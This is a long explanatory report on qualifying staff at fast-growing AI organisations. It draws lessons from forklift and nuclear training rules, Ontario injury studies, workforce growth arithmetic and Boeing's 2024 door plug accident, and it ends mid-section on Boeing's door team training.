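# How fast-growing AI organisations train and qualify staff for safety-relevant work

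## What it means to qualify a worker, and how fast hiring strains it

An employer whose staff do hazardous work has to decide when each new worker may do each task alone, a decision safety specialists call qualification. Forklift drivers, reactor operators and air traffic controllers all go through some version of it, and US federal rules specify how employers must make and record it. Organisations that develop and test artificial intelligence (AI) now face the same decision. Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, have hired quickly, as have some of the contractors and testing bodies that work with them. Some of the new staff do work in which a mistake can harm people outside the organisation.

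An engineer, for instance, sets up an evaluation environment, the isolated computer system where testers try out a model's abilities before release. If the engineer leaves a network connection open, a model told to attack a practice target may reach a real one. A safety operator sits in a self-driving car under test and must brake when the software misses a pedestrian. A rater reads two chatbot answers to a question about a drug dose and marks the better one, and developers then train the model on thousands of such marks. When a customer reports that a model has exposed private data, the incident responder on duty must decide whether to switch the model off and whom to tell. An auditor checks whether a developer ran the safety tests it claims to have run, and must know enough to spot a test that no model could fail.

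### Training, experience and qualification

Training is what other people have taught a worker, and experience is what the worker has already done. Qualification is a recorded decision that a named person may do a named task without supervision, because that person has shown the competence to do it. An engineer who joins an AI company after ten years of running office networks has experience, but she may have had no training in isolating a model under test. She is not qualified for that task until someone with the authority to judge has watched her do it and recorded the result. A graduate who has just finished a course on the subject is also unqualified, despite having the training, and lacks the experience.

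The American rule for forklift drivers separates training from evaluation. According to the *Powered Industrial Trucks (Forklift) eTool* from OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator, an employer must give drivers formal instruction and practical exercises, then evaluate each driver's performance before letting him or her work with the truck. A driver who learned a topic in an earlier job can skip that part of the training, but only if the employer has evaluated the driver and found him or her competent. A driver who moves to a different type of truck needs further training and another evaluation. This is the idea behind task-specific qualification, which covers one task or one piece of equipment and is much better evidence that someone can do that work than a degree or a job title.

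### One engineer, from hiring to requalification

The US Department of Energy's *Personnel Selection, Training, Qualification, and Certification Requirements for DOE Nuclear Facilities* (2026) is much more demanding than the forklift rule. The department approved this order in August 2026 for contractors at its nuclear sites. Neither rule covers AI work, but an AI company could borrow nearly every step in them. Suppose such a company hires an engineer to build evaluation environments.

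Qualifying a worker starts before she arrives. Someone has to do a job analysis, a detailed list of the job's tasks, and turn it into a written training standard. The standard specifies what she must be able to do in each task, how an assessor will test it, and where the record goes. The company also needs selection criteria. Under the Department of Energy's order, a contractor may accept relevant experience in place of a degree, case by case, which would suit a field as young as AI testing.

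OSHA divides the forklift syllabus into topics about the truck, such as steering, capacity and stability, and topics about the workplace, such as ramps, floor surfaces and pedestrian traffic. The engineer's instruction would likewise cover the isolation software and the company's own network: which machines can reach the internet, who else uses them, and what an outside contractor has changed since last month. A newcomer from a rival firm may know the software well but nothing about the network.

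She then begins on-the-job training, learning the task by doing it beside someone who already can. OSHA lets trainees drive only under the direct supervision of a person able to train and judge them, and only where their driving endangers nobody. The Department of Energy's definition of direct supervision requires a qualified person to be there in person and continuously, to have supervision as his or her immediate responsibility, and to be able to step in before the trainee does something unsafe or irreversible. A senior colleague who answers questions by chat message between his own tasks does not meet that definition. Watching does not count as taking part. Candidates for reactor operator at the department's highest-hazard reactors spend at least three months full time with an operating crew, with no unrelated duties, and handle the controls while a certified operator observes.

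There is some evidence that workers learn things at this stage that they cannot learn in a classroom. *Active learning and sector-specific simulations mitigate the first-month injury risk*, a 2026 review of safety training for young workers, cites interviews with Canadian apprentices who often sidestepped safety rules to meet production demands unless experienced co-workers showed them how to balance the two.

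An assessor then tests the engineer against the written standard by asking her questions and watching her build an environment. If she passes part of the test, the company may give her a provisional qualification for a limited range of work. If she passes all of it, she gets her sign-off, a record in which an authorised assessor confirms that she has met the standard for the task. OSHA requires this record to give only the driver's name, the dates of training and evaluation, and the name of whoever did the training or evaluation. The last entry matters most because it makes one identifiable person answerable for the judgement. For its most sensitive posts, the Department of Energy adds a step called certification, which includes an oral examination and a written endorsement from a manager other than the candidate's direct supervisor. The department's stated reason is to involve senior management,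 but the step also takes the final decision away from the supervisor, who may be short of staff and keen to have another worker.

Workers who have been signed off are tested again after a set time, a long gap in practice, or a change in the task or equipment. This is called requalification. Forklift drivers must be evaluated at least every three years, and need extra training after an accident, a near miss, an unsafe manoeuvre or a relevant change in the workplace. Under the nuclear order, workers must requalify at least every five years, with extensions of no more than one year. Anyone who misses the date without an approved extension goes back to working under direct supervision. The contractor must also set rules for people returning from long absences, and for operations too infrequent to keep anyone in practice. Operators of the highest-hazard reactors must spend at least 12 hours a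 quarter on the job, in blocks of at least four hours, and those who fall short must work 12 supervised hours before resuming their duties. For the engineer, a fixed interval would probably be a weaker trigger than a change in her tools, which may happen several times a year. Each change that affects how the isolation works is a reason to test her again.

All of this takes time, but neither rule requires the full qualification process for every job. The Department of Energy lets contractors match the rigour of a programme to the hazard, a principle it calls the graded approach. It also lets them consider managers qualified once they meet the selection criteria and take up the post. Managers with nuclear safety responsibilities must still complete training specific to the facility. OSHA warns employers that training will not eliminate accidents without supervision, maintenance and sensible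 workplace design.

### The arithmetic of growth

Every step on the engineer's path uses up the time of somebody who is already qualified, and fast hiring makes such people scarce. Suppose an organisation starts the year with N staff, grows by a fraction g during the year, and loses a fraction a of the people it started with. It ends the year with (1 + g)N staff. Of these, (1 − a)N were there at the start, so the other (g + a)N have less than a year's service. The newcomers' share of the staff is

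(g + a)/(1 + g)

and the number of newcomers for each experienced worker is

(g + a)/(1 − a).

If an organisation grows from 1,000 to 2,000 staff in a year while 100 of the original staff leave, its growth rate g is 1 and its attrition rate a is 0.1. It ends the year with 900 experienced workers and 1,100 new ones. Newcomers then make up 55% of the staff, or about 1.2 for each experienced colleague.

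The calculation assumes that no new hire leaves within the year. In practice some do, and if the organisation still ends the year with 2,000 people, it has hired replacements for them. New hires still make up 55% of staff, but more people have gone through training. If one new hire in five left, the organisation would have had to hire 1,375 people to keep 1,100.

With 10% of the original staff leaving, other rates of growth give these results:

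| Growth in the year | Share with under a year's service | New workers per experienced worker |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.11 |
| 25% | 28% | 0.39 |
| 50% | 40% | 0.67 |
| 100% | 55% | 1.22 |
| 200% | 70% | 2.33 |

For comparison, 22% of American workers had been in their jobs for less than a year in January 2020, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics data reported by Claims Journal (2022), a trade publication for insurers. The share is only slightly higher at a firm that grows by a quarter in a year, but it is two and a half times as high at a firm that doubles. AI laboratories have grown about this fast.

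Departures strain training more than they raise the newcomers' share of staff. If 30% of the original staff leave during the doubling, that share rises from 55% to 65%, but the number of newcomers per experienced worker goes up by half, from 1.2 to nearly 1.9, because each departure removes a possible teacher and adds a newcomer to train. Boeing had this problem without doubling in size, after losing many experienced workers in the years before its 2024 door plug accident.

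A second year of doubling makes matters worse, but the formula doesn't show this because it counts anyone with a year's service as experienced. If the 2,000 staff become 4,000, and 10% leave again regardless of length of service, about 810 of the original 1,000 remain, a fifth of the staff. More than half of the "experienced" workers teaching the newcomers were newcomers themselves a year earlier.

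The ceiling on safe hiring follows from how many trainees one person can supervise. Say that one in five of the 900 experienced staff trains others, that each of these 180 trainers can take two people at a time, and that a trainee needs six months to reach sign-off. Each trainer then brings on four people a year, and all of them together 720. The organisation has hired 1,100. The other 380 must wait, or work under supervision that exists mainly on paper, or go ahead unqualified. More generally, if an organisation can qualify c newcomers a year for each experienced worker, and wants to qualify everyone it hires, its growth cannot exceed

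c(1 − a) − a.

In the example, c is 0.8 and the ceiling is 62%. Cutting the training from six months to three doubles c and raises the ceiling to 134% with no extra trainers, which will appeal to a manager under pressure to grow. The formula leaves out the ordinary work that trainers give up, and it assumes that recruits arrive evenly through the year, when they may come in a rush. On the other hand, people who qualify in the spring can help train those who arrive in the autumn, though with only a few months' practice.

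American air traffic control works under a ceiling of this kind. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which trains and employs the controllers, ties its hiring to the capacity of its academy in Oklahoma City, where the number of contract instructors limits how many trainees can pass through, according to its *Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan*. The *Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026-2028* reports that the agency took on 2,028 trainees in fiscal 2025, the most since 2008. AVweb's *FAA Budget Request Seeks 2,300 Controller Trainees* reports that the transport department's inspector general announced an audit into instructor shortages at the academy and a failure rate above 30% in fiscal 2024. At a failure rate of 30%, an employer has to start about 143 trainees to qualify 100. The FAA's 2012 workforce plan put the average share of trainees among its controllers over forty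 years at 26%, with a range from 15% to 50%. Even the top of that range is below the 55% for a firm that doubles, although the two figures are not quite comparable because a controller may remain a trainee for more than a year.

### Accidents and time in the job

A high share of newcomers is dangerous if newcomers make more mistakes than experienced staff. Nobody keeps a general count of mistakes, but insurers do count injuries, and the most detailed studies come from the Institute for Work & Health, a research centre in Toronto. *Trial by fire* (Breslin and Smith, 2006) compared workers' compensation claims in Ontario with labour force surveys of the hours worked by people with different lengths of service. It adjusted for age, sex, occupation and industry, and counted only first claims, in case an old injury had made a new one more likely. According to the institute's summary, *“Newness”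 and the risk of occupational injury* (2009), workers in their first month claimed for lost working time at four times the rate of those with more than a year in the job. The ratio was five for men and 3.3 for women. By the second month the rate had fallen by almost half, but it was still double that of workers with more than a year's service.

In 2013, *Examining job tenure and lost-time claim rates in Ontario, Canada*, by Morassaei, Breslin and colleagues, extended this analysis from the year 2000 to the ten years from 1999 to 2008. It covered 549,829 claims from people who had made no other claim in the previous two years. Before adjustment, workers in their first month had 3.21 times the claim rate of those with 13 months or more in the job. Adjusting for age, occupation, industry and calendar year changed little. Among men, the adjusted ratio was 3.17 in the first month and 1.46 in months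 nine to twelve. Claims in Ontario fell for everyone over the decade, but the gap between first-month workers and the rest stayed wide, so whatever made workplaces safer did not remove the extra risk to new workers.

The two studies differ on age. Breslin and Smith found somewhat higher rates among teenagers and young adults, even after allowing for time in the job. Morassaei and colleagues found that new workers under 25 had lower rates than older new workers, and that people over 45 had the highest risk of all in the first month. One explanation they offer is that employers give older recruits more hazardous work, wrongly assuming that past experience has prepared them for it.

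A wider review of the literature supports the main finding, but less strongly. Breslin, Dollack and colleagues (2019) judged 51 studies good enough to include in *Are new workers at elevated risk for work injury?*. Twelve of them defined a new worker as someone with a year or less in the job or firm, according to the Institute for Work & Health's *Review confirms prevention system’s message about injury risks and new workers* (2019). Six of the twelve dealt with acute injuries such as cuts and falls, and four of these showed a higher risk for newcomers. The other six dealt with strains and similar disorders, and their evidence was inconclusive. The review included no attempt to replicate the first-month figure from Ontario, and no study that refuted it.

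Newer publications often give shares of accidents, which are easy to misread. The 2026 review of young workers' training cites a finding from technical institutes in Bhutan that 67% of accidents happened to people with less than a month's employment. The accident rate can't be calculated without knowing how many people were that new. *Occupational Injuries During the First Month of Tenure Among Teen Workers* (Hurtado, Madjlesi and Boyd, 2025) quotes official figures that around 70% of American workers aged 16 to 19 have been in their jobs for a year or less. In that age group, first-year workers would suffer most of the injuries even if being new carried no extra risk. Figures in Claims Journal allow a slightly better comparison. First-year employees made 38% of the claims at one American insurer in 2021, and they were 22% of the national workforce the year before. Taken at face value, this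 means roughly twice the claim rate of other workers, but the insurer's customers may not resemble the whole country, and 2021 was a busy year for hiring.

An Ontario study by Emile Tompa and Miao Fang, also reported by the Institute for Work & Health, examined growth itself, using firm-level records from 1998 to 2002 and adjusting for industry risk and each firm's claims record. Firms that had grown by more than 25% in a year had total claim rates about 8% higher than firms of stable size, and newly opened firms had rates 25% higher. The 8% difference is about what one would expect from a larger share of new workers, though it sounds small beside a fourfold risk. If first-year workers have twice the claim rate of the others, increasing their share from 22% to 28% raises a firm's overall rate by 5%, and increasing it from 22% to 40% raises the rate by 15%.

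It is less clear why newcomers get hurt more often, which is the more important question for anyone who designs training. Lack of skill is only one possible reason. *Piecewise exponential models to assess the influence of job-specific experience*, a study of hourly factory workers, notes that new hires differ from other workers in age and health, and that they commonly start on the least desirable tasks and move to safer ones later. *Overrepresentation of New Workers in Jobs with Multiple Carcinogen Exposures in Canada* (2024) lends this some support. The Ontario researchers could not rule out this explanation, because they had only two broad groups of industries and three of occupations, and no data on each worker's earlier jobs. Peter Smith and Cameron Mustard found that over 75% of first-year employees in Canada's Workplace and Employee Survey reported no health and safety training from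 their employer, so the injury figures do not show that training fails.

None of these researchers counted mistakes in software work. An injury claim is recorded when a worker is hurt, misses at least a day and the employer fills in a form. A badly configured evaluation environment causes no immediate injury, so the engineer may learn of the error months later from a stranger, or never, and no insurer records such errors by length of service. Morassaei and colleagues found that being new had the largest effect in manual jobs. Machinery, tools and falls accounted for a larger share of newcomers' injuries than of other workers', and desk work mostly lacks those hazards. Software teams can also have a colleague or an automated test check a change before it takes effect. But one wrong setting in a shared template affects every test that uses it, whereas a fall usually injures one person.

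The higher risk among new workers is more likely to carry over to AI companies than the size of the increase, so it would be a mistake to tell an AI company that its new engineers are three or four times as error-prone as its experienced ones. New workers in non-manual jobs also had raised claim rates, and people of every age were at high risk again when they started somewhere new. If anything, the studies understate this pattern, because Morassaei and colleagues measured service from the date of hire and so counted someone who had just moved to an unfamiliar post in the same firm as experienced. An AI company that wants a figure for its own staff would have to collect the data itself, for instance by recording each error that reviewers catch and how long ago the engineer who made it was signed off.

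## Nuclear plant staff after Three Mile Island

For decades, federal rules have required American nuclear plants to revise their training based on how trained staff perform on the job, so plants must keep records of that performance. The rules grew out of the accident at Three Mile Island, where operators who had passed their licensing examinations made the wrong decision.

Early on 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania opened to lower the pressure in a reactor's cooling system, then failed to close. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. The operators thought the valve was shut because a light on the control panel had gone out, but the light showed only whether the valve had been sent a signal to shut. Other instruments showed that the pressuriser, the tank that controls the system's pressure, was filling up. The operators had been trained to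 avoid overfilling the system, so they cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water, and about half the reactor core melted.

A commission appointed by President Carter and chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny reported in October 1979 that the operators' training had been greatly deficient. The training may have been good enough for normal running, but too little of it dealt with serious accidents. The simulator the operators had practised on could not reproduce a pressuriser filling while the pressure fell. Yet the plant's training met the standards of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, and its candidates had scored above the national average in the licensing examinations. Kemeny's commission also blamed the accident on confusing procedures, the layout of the control room, and the failure of the manufacturer and the NRC to act on warnings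 from a similar incident at another plant.

The electricity companies responded in December 1979 by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects its members' plants and shares lessons from incidents. It also runs an accreditation scheme in which a separate body, the National Nuclear Accrediting Board, judges whether each plant's training programmes are good enough. According to an NRC history of the training rules, the board first met formally in August 1983, and five programmes at Duke Power's Oconee plant gained accreditation.

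By then Congress had told the NRC to regulate training itself. In February 1984 the agency's staff proposed requiring plants to use the systems approach to training, rather than fixing the education and experience needed for each job. The armed forces already used this method, which derives training from an analysis of the job. The commissioners preferred to rely on INPO's accreditation and issued a policy statement without binding requirements. Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued, and in 1990 a federal appeals court ruled that the policy statement fell short of what Congress had asked for. The NRC made the method compulsory in 1993 in a rule titled *Training and Qualification of Nuclear Power Plant Personnel*.

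### One task through the five elements

The legal definition of the systems approach is in section 55.4 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, usually written 10 CFR 55.4. It has five elements, according to eCFR's *Operators' Licenses*, the government's online text of the rule:

1. a systematic analysis of the job
2. learning objectives drawn from that analysis
3. training designed around the objectives
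4. tests of whether trainees have mastered them
5. revision of the training in the light of how trained staff perform at work

An inspector can check a training programme by picking one task and following it through every stage. The NRC's *Training Review Criteria and Procedures*, a draft manual for inspectors published in July 2026, calls this a vertical slice review. The example below uses the task that went wrong at Three Mile Island, stopping a leak through a relief valve. Its details are illustrative and do not come from any one plant's programme.

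Operators, supervisors, subject experts and trainers begin the analysis by drawing up a task list together. The manual advises against leaving this to one person, even an expert, and against reusing the list from an earlier reactor design. Each task needs one verb, one object, a definite beginning and end, and an observable result. For example, "Isolate a stuck-open relief valve" begins when the valve stays open after the pressure has dropped, and ends when the operator has closed a second valve on the same pipe and confirmed that the leak has stopped. "Understand the cooling system" does not meet these requirements, because nobody could say when a trainee had finished it. Boeing had no task list for on-the-job training at its 737 factory before the door plug accident of 2024.

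The team then decides which tasks need formal training, usually by rating each one for difficulty, importance and frequency. An easy job that people do every day may need none. Recognising a stuck relief valve is hard, missing one is dangerous, and an operator may never meet one in a whole career. Most staff get no chance to practise this nonroutine task in their daily work, so they need both initial training and regular refreshers.

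Next, the team breaks the task down into its starting conditions, critical steps, time limits and equipment, and the alternative steps to take if, say, the second valve also sticks. It also lists what an operator has to know, including the vital fact that steam forming in the reactor can push water up into the pressuriser, so that the system looks full while it is losing water. The crew at Three Mile Island did not grasp this in time.

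The trainers use this analysis to write learning objectives, each with an action, a condition and a standard. For the relief valve, the objective might be to isolate the valve (the action) in a simulated plant where the pressure is falling and the pressuriser is filling (the condition), within a set time and without cutting back the emergency cooling (the standard).

To meet the objective, trainees would learn the physics of boiling coolant in a classroom and then face the fault in a simulator. Under the NRC's rules, a simulator modelled on a particular plant must respond as that plant would in normal operation and in accidents, and the company must correct any discrepancies it finds. Without that requirement, a crew could train for many hours on a simulator that never reproduces the fault they most need to recognise.

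To test mastery, an instructor starts the fault without warning, and an assessor scores the trainee against the standard in the objective. A trainee who recites the procedure correctly but cuts back the cooling water fails.

The fifth element begins after the trainee has qualified. Suppose supervisors notice during drills that experienced crews take too long to spot the leak. According to the manual, the plant should first find out whether the cause is a lack of knowledge or skill, which more training could fix, or something else, such as faulty equipment, a poor procedure or the attitude of the workforce. The misleading light at Three Mile Island was an equipment fault, and a gauge that shows the valve's true position helps every crew at once. Once the plant has installed the gauge, the trainers must compare it with the task list, revise the analysis, and change the objectives and tests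 to match. New procedures, incidents at other plants and complaints from trainees can start the same process.

A plant can complete all the documents and still train people badly. In one example from the draft manual, a plant can prove that it carried out a job analysis but has wrongly recorded one task as needing no training. The inspector gives the plant a 1 for having the document and a 0 for its quality. The manual also covers criterion validity, which is whether success in training leads to better performance in the field. The licensing examinations before 1979 lacked criterion validity for the accident that mattered most, since candidates with above-average scores could not recognise that accident.

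### Licences, and the staff who do not need one

Nobody may operate the controls of a commercial reactor without a licence from the NRC, apart from trainees working under the direction, and in the presence, of a licensed operator. The systems approach extends to many other people. The NRC's rule 10 CFR 50.120 covers nine groups:

- non-licensed operators
- shift supervisors
- shift technical advisors, who give the crew engineering advice
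- instrument and control technicians
- electrical maintenance staff
- mechanical maintenance staff
- radiation protection technicians
- chemistry technicians
- engineering support staff

A company building a nuclear plant must have its training programme in place 18 months before it loads fuel. Rules on the competence of AI staff are far less specific.

The eCFR text sets out a longer qualification process for control room staff. An applicant must complete the company's training and carry out at least five significant operations that change the reactor's power or the rate of its chain reaction, either at the plant or on a simulator. The applicant must also pass a written examination on subjects from reactor physics to emergency procedures, and an operating test that includes a walk through the plant. The company may write both tests, but the NRC must approve them. An applicant can reapply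 two months after a first failure, six months after a second, and two years after any later one.

A licence class commonly lasts 18 months to two years, and many candidates have already spent several years at the plant as non-licensed operators. The licence is valid for one facility only. It expires after six years or when the operator leaves the company, so an operator who moves to a competitor's plant needs a new one. The NRC can waive the examination and test only for someone who has extensive recent experience at a comparable plant and has learned the new plant's procedures.

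To stay in practice, licensed operators must also work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter, about five times the minimum that the Department of Energy sets for operators of its own highest-hazard reactors. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under the direction of a licensed operator, including a full tour of the plant, before returning to the job.

Requalification runs in cycles of up to two years. Operators must pass an operating test every year and a comprehensive written examination once in each cycle. The standard programme lists 27 operations and faults, of which operators must practise twelve every year, including loss of coolant, and the rest every two years. Most of the faults would be too dangerous to create in a working reactor, so crews practise them on a simulator. If the NRC approves, a plant may replace parts of the standard programme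 with a programme it has developed through the systems approach.

INPO's accrediting board reviews training programmes at regular intervals and can renew a programme's accreditation, put the programme on probation or withdraw its accreditation. Probation usually lasts about six months. The programme remains accredited and its graduates keep their jobs and licences, but the plant must correct the faults and its managers must defend the programme before the board again. The NRC accepts accreditation as proof that a large conventional reactor meets the training rules, so a plant that lost accreditation would have to show the NRC directly that it complies. The threat is serious for the managers involved, but the public can't easily judge how well it works because INPO keeps most of its findings confidential.

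### Whether the training made plants safer

American reactors performed much better after 1979. By the industry's count, a typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one by the late 1990s. The NRC counted about 2.4 significant events per reactor in 1985 and about 0.1 in 1997. The Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics office, calculated that reactors produced 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000.

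Output is a poor measure of safety, because a plant can raise it by postponing repairs. Shutdowns and significant events fell while output rose, which is more reassuring than the rise in output alone. None of the three figures directly measures the risk of another meltdown, and meltdowns are too rare to estimate a trend by counting them.

It is much harder to establish how much of the improvement came from training, because other things changed too. After the accident the NRC also required plants to rewrite their emergency procedures, review their control rooms, install clearer instruments and put a technical adviser on each shift. INPO's inspectors visited every plant, and companies began to share incident reports. Around forty more reactors entered service during the 1980s, and new reactors tend to have more faults in their first years, so the average would have improved as they aged even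 without changes to training. Several older plants closed in the 1990s. Later in that decade, firms that ran many reactors began to buy single plants and impose their own methods.

The dates don't show whether training improved output either. INPO's board began accrediting programmes in 1983, but the plants' average output hardly changed until 1988. Training may have had little effect on output, or it may have taken several years for enough staff to go through the new programmes. Comparing output before and after the 1993 rule doesn't help, because most plants were already using the method by then. No group of American plants stayed outside the scheme to serve as a comparison. A researcher could compare plants accredited early with those accredited late, but the early ones were probably better managed to begin with.

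Qualification cannot prevent every kind of failure. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room. The operators held licences and knew how to run the reactor, but the plant needed better supervision and managers who would act on what they saw.

The case for the training therefore depends more on how it works than on the statistics. Before 1979 crews could not practise the fault that destroyed the reactor at Three Mile Island, and now they must practise loss of coolant every year. This change very likely helped, but no one can say how much of the improvement it explains.

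### What the method costs

The method is slow. In the previous section's example, six months of training limited safe growth to 62% a year. If training took two years, as it can for a reactor operator, the limit would fall to 8%. Nuclear plants can accept this because they know years in advance how many operators they will need. A company that intends to double in size within the year can use the full process only for its few most dangerous tasks.

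It also produces a lot of paperwork. Under the draft manual, inspectors should look for an approved procedure, documented results, and records of review and approval for almost every step of the analysis. Plants must keep each operator's requalification examinations, answers and test results until the licence is renewed, which may be six years. Some of these records are useful, since an inspector could not trace a task through the programme without them. But keeping them takes up the time of trainers and experienced staff, who are in shortest supply at a growing organisation.

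The third drawback is that the method works best when tasks stay the same. A reactor may run for decades with much the same valves and pumps, so a careful analysis remains useful for years. Even the nuclear industry is starting to have trouble as tasks change. The NRC manual warns that in highly automated reactors, operators will mostly supervise systems that act on their own, and that a traditional list of physical actions may leave out much of what they need to know. It recommends also analysing mental work, such as how an operator interprets a system's output or recognises that the automation has failed.

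The engineer who builds test environments for AI models has the same difficulty because her tools change so often. A detailed analysis of one piece of software could be out of date before anyone had finished training on it. Other parts of her job change less, and an employer could write lasting standards for them. For example, she has to confirm that a model under test cannot reach the internet, whatever software she uses.

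Defenders of the method in the industry reply that it can also reduce training. Rating tasks by difficulty, importance and frequency removes the easy ones from the syllabus. Trainees can skip material they already know if the plant documents a good reason, and a needs analysis may show that a new gauge would help more than another course. Plant owners also have a commercial reason to train well, because a reactor that shuts down unexpectedly earns nothing. When the industry launched Delivering the Nuclear Promise, a 2015 campaign to cut its operating costs, it kept accreditation. These arguments are reasonable, but they come from companies that have already paid to set up their programmes, whereas a new employer would have to do the first job analysis from scratch.

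### The rules in 2026

The definition of the systems approach and the licensing rules described above were still in force in July 2026. The NRC has also extended the method to new types of reactor. Campbell (2026) reports in *Navigating Nuclear* that on 25 March the agency affirmed Part 53, a voluntary alternative route to licensing commercial reactors. Plants that take this route must still base their staff training on a systems approach (eCFR, *Training and qualification of commercial nuclear personnel*). INPO has not yet developed an accreditation programme for advanced reactors, so the NRC will have to review their training itself.

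Operator licensing may soon become more flexible. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale and issue final rules by late November 2026. The NRC plans to change the rules on operators' licences, according to its *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*. Its slides for *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026) gave April 2026 as the expected publication date for the proposed licensing rules, but the agency later moved the date to June.

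*Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026), published in September on the trade site ISSSource, summarises a proposal that would "add flexibility for licensing reactor control-room staff" and reduce routine record-keeping, among other changes. The public has 30 days to comment once the proposal appears in the Federal Register, which leaves the NRC little time to meet the November deadline.

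FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, is losing staff faster than usual and that the White House's budget proposal for fiscal 2027 would cut nearly 200 more full-time posts. NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told a congressional hearing in May that the most experienced staff had left and that "they'll be replaced by interns and fellows". The agency still has to approve operators' examinations and judge training programmes for types of reactor that few of its staff have inspected.

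## Boeing's 737 factory and the door plug accident of 2024

Between 2018 and 2021 Boeing lost much of the experienced workforce at its 737 factory, and from 2022 it hired quickly to raise production again. In September 2023 workers there opened a panel in the side of a new aircraft and closed it without putting back the four bolts that held it in place. The panel came off in flight less than four months later.

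On 5 January 2024, Alaska Airlines flight 1282, a Boeing 737-9 (a version of the 737 MAX), left Portland, Oregon, with 177 people on board. Six minutes after take-off, at about 14,800 feet, the door plug broke away and left a hole beside row 26. The escaping air tore the shirt off a fifteen-year-old boy and threw open the cockpit door. The two seats nearest the hole happened to be empty. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries, and the pilots landed back at Portland 14 minutes after the plug came off.

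The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, spent almost 18 months on the case. In *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025, AIR-25-04), the board concluded that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to give its factory staff the training, guidance and oversight they needed to follow the company's process for removing parts. It named ineffective oversight by the FAA, which regulates aircraft makers, as a contributing factor.

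### From five rivets to a missing panel

The panel, called a door plug, fills an opening in the fuselage where some airlines have an emergency exit. Twelve fittings along its sides rest against pads on the frame and stop the cabin pressure from pushing it out, so the plug can come off only if it first slides upward past the pads. Four bolts stop it from sliding upward. According to a Boeing engineering review, either of the two lower bolts alone would have held the plug in place.

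Boeing's supplier Spirit AeroSystems built the fuselage in Wichita, Kansas, and fitted the plug with all four bolts. The fuselage reached Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, on 31 August 2023. The next day Boeing staff found five damaged rivets in the frame just forward of the plug. Spirit had contractors at the factory to repair such faults, but they could reach these rivets only with the plug open, and only Boeing staff could open it.

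The two companies argued about the rivets for over two weeks. On 6 September a Spirit contract mechanic recorded that he had replaced them, but a Boeing inspector found that they had only been repainted. Spirit later explained that the mechanic had confused the aircraft with another one. Spirit then declared the damage acceptable, but Boeing rejected this. Boeing staff escalated the dispute through three levels of management while the aircraft continued along the production line. By 17 September it had reached the last of the line's ten positions. That evening someone noted in the factory's tracking system that anyone who had to remove something needed to write a removal record first.

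A removal record is the form Boeing uses when workers disturb a part that inspectors have already accepted. It cancels the earlier acceptance, lists the steps for restoring the part, and specifies who must sign for each step, ending with a quality inspector. Nobody created a removal record for the plug. A record would have listed refitting the bolts as a step, and an inspector would have had to confirm it.

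According to another note, from 7 a.m. on 18 September, the door manager said that a mechanic was opening the door, and the plug was certainly open by 11. During the late shift, a technician from a different team had to move the stand the plug was resting on, so he strapped the plug up and left it hanging loosely in its frame. The following evening, Boeing employees exchanged text messages about refitting the cabin interior now that the rivets were done. One message included a photograph of the closed plug, with no bolts in the three visible positions. Boeing allowed only its door team to close a plug, and no one from that team was on duty.

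On 20 September a quality inspector signed off the job that included the rivet repair. She checked that the others had completed their signatures and did not look at the aircraft. Wall panels already covered the plug by then, and without a removal record she could not have known from the system that anyone had opened it. Boeing delivered the aircraft to Alaska Airlines about three months before the accident. Lines of dirt on the recovered plug showed investigators that it had moved gradually upward by fractions of an inch on earlier flights. They judged that a pilot walking round the aircraft before departure could not readily have noticed the movement.

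### A factory short of experience

Before 2018 Boeing built about 52 of its 737s a month. After two fatal crashes of the 737 MAX it cut production and stopped hiring, even to replace people who left. The pandemic led more people to leave, particularly those old enough to retire, and output fell below 10 a month. In 2022 Boeing set out to return to its former rate. It hired many people with no manufacturing experience, and by the time of the accident it was building 30 to 38 aircraft a month.

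The head of the 737 programme told the NTSB that the share of employees with more than ten years' experience had fallen over the previous decade from nearly half to between 25 and 30%. Boeing used to hire people who had already worked on aircraft for suppliers, airlines, repair shops or the armed forces, but after the pandemic, according to its senior vice president of quality, more and more recruits had "no aerospace experience whatsoever". By early 2023 experienced employees were reporting that the newcomers needed more training. When investigators asked the senior vice president whether Boeing had assessed the safety risks of this change, she said she was not aware of any assessment.

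The NTSB considered that a fairly inexperienced workforce can still meet quality and safety standards if the employer provides thorough training, clear guidance and effective oversight. It criticised Boeing for never working out whether it was providing them. The board wanted a change management assessment, in which a company identifies the hazards that a change could create, estimates the risk from each, and puts controls in place before anything goes wrong. The company also measures performance before, during and after the change. The NTSB concluded that Boeing missed an opportunity to protect quality by not doing this for its new workforce.

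Boeing monitored its factory closely, with measures such as the number of defects and the time each aircraft took to build. But nobody analysed a measure further until it crossed a set threshold, and by then workers had already made the defects. Before raising output, the company also reviewed its readiness, covering matters that could hold up production, such as the supply of parts and the number of workers available. A headcount does not distinguish a recruit in his third month from a mechanic with 25 years on the job.

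Length of service would not have been a much better guide. All five door team members the NTSB interviewed had more than a year's service, enough to count as experienced in the growth arithmetic. Four had worked on 737 doors for 18 to 23 months, and one of those four had been at Boeing for 15 years, but none of the four had ever opened a door plug.

### How Boeing trained the door team

New production workers at Renton took an initial course and had to pass proficiency checks before Boeing released them to the line. They then learned their specific jobs from colleagues. One member of the door team described this as shadowing another worker for a few months. Boeing did not require a task list for this stage, grading of trainees or a record of what they had learned. Training for the specific work, where a mistake could end up in a finished aircraft, therefore depended on the judgement of whoever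 was teaching.

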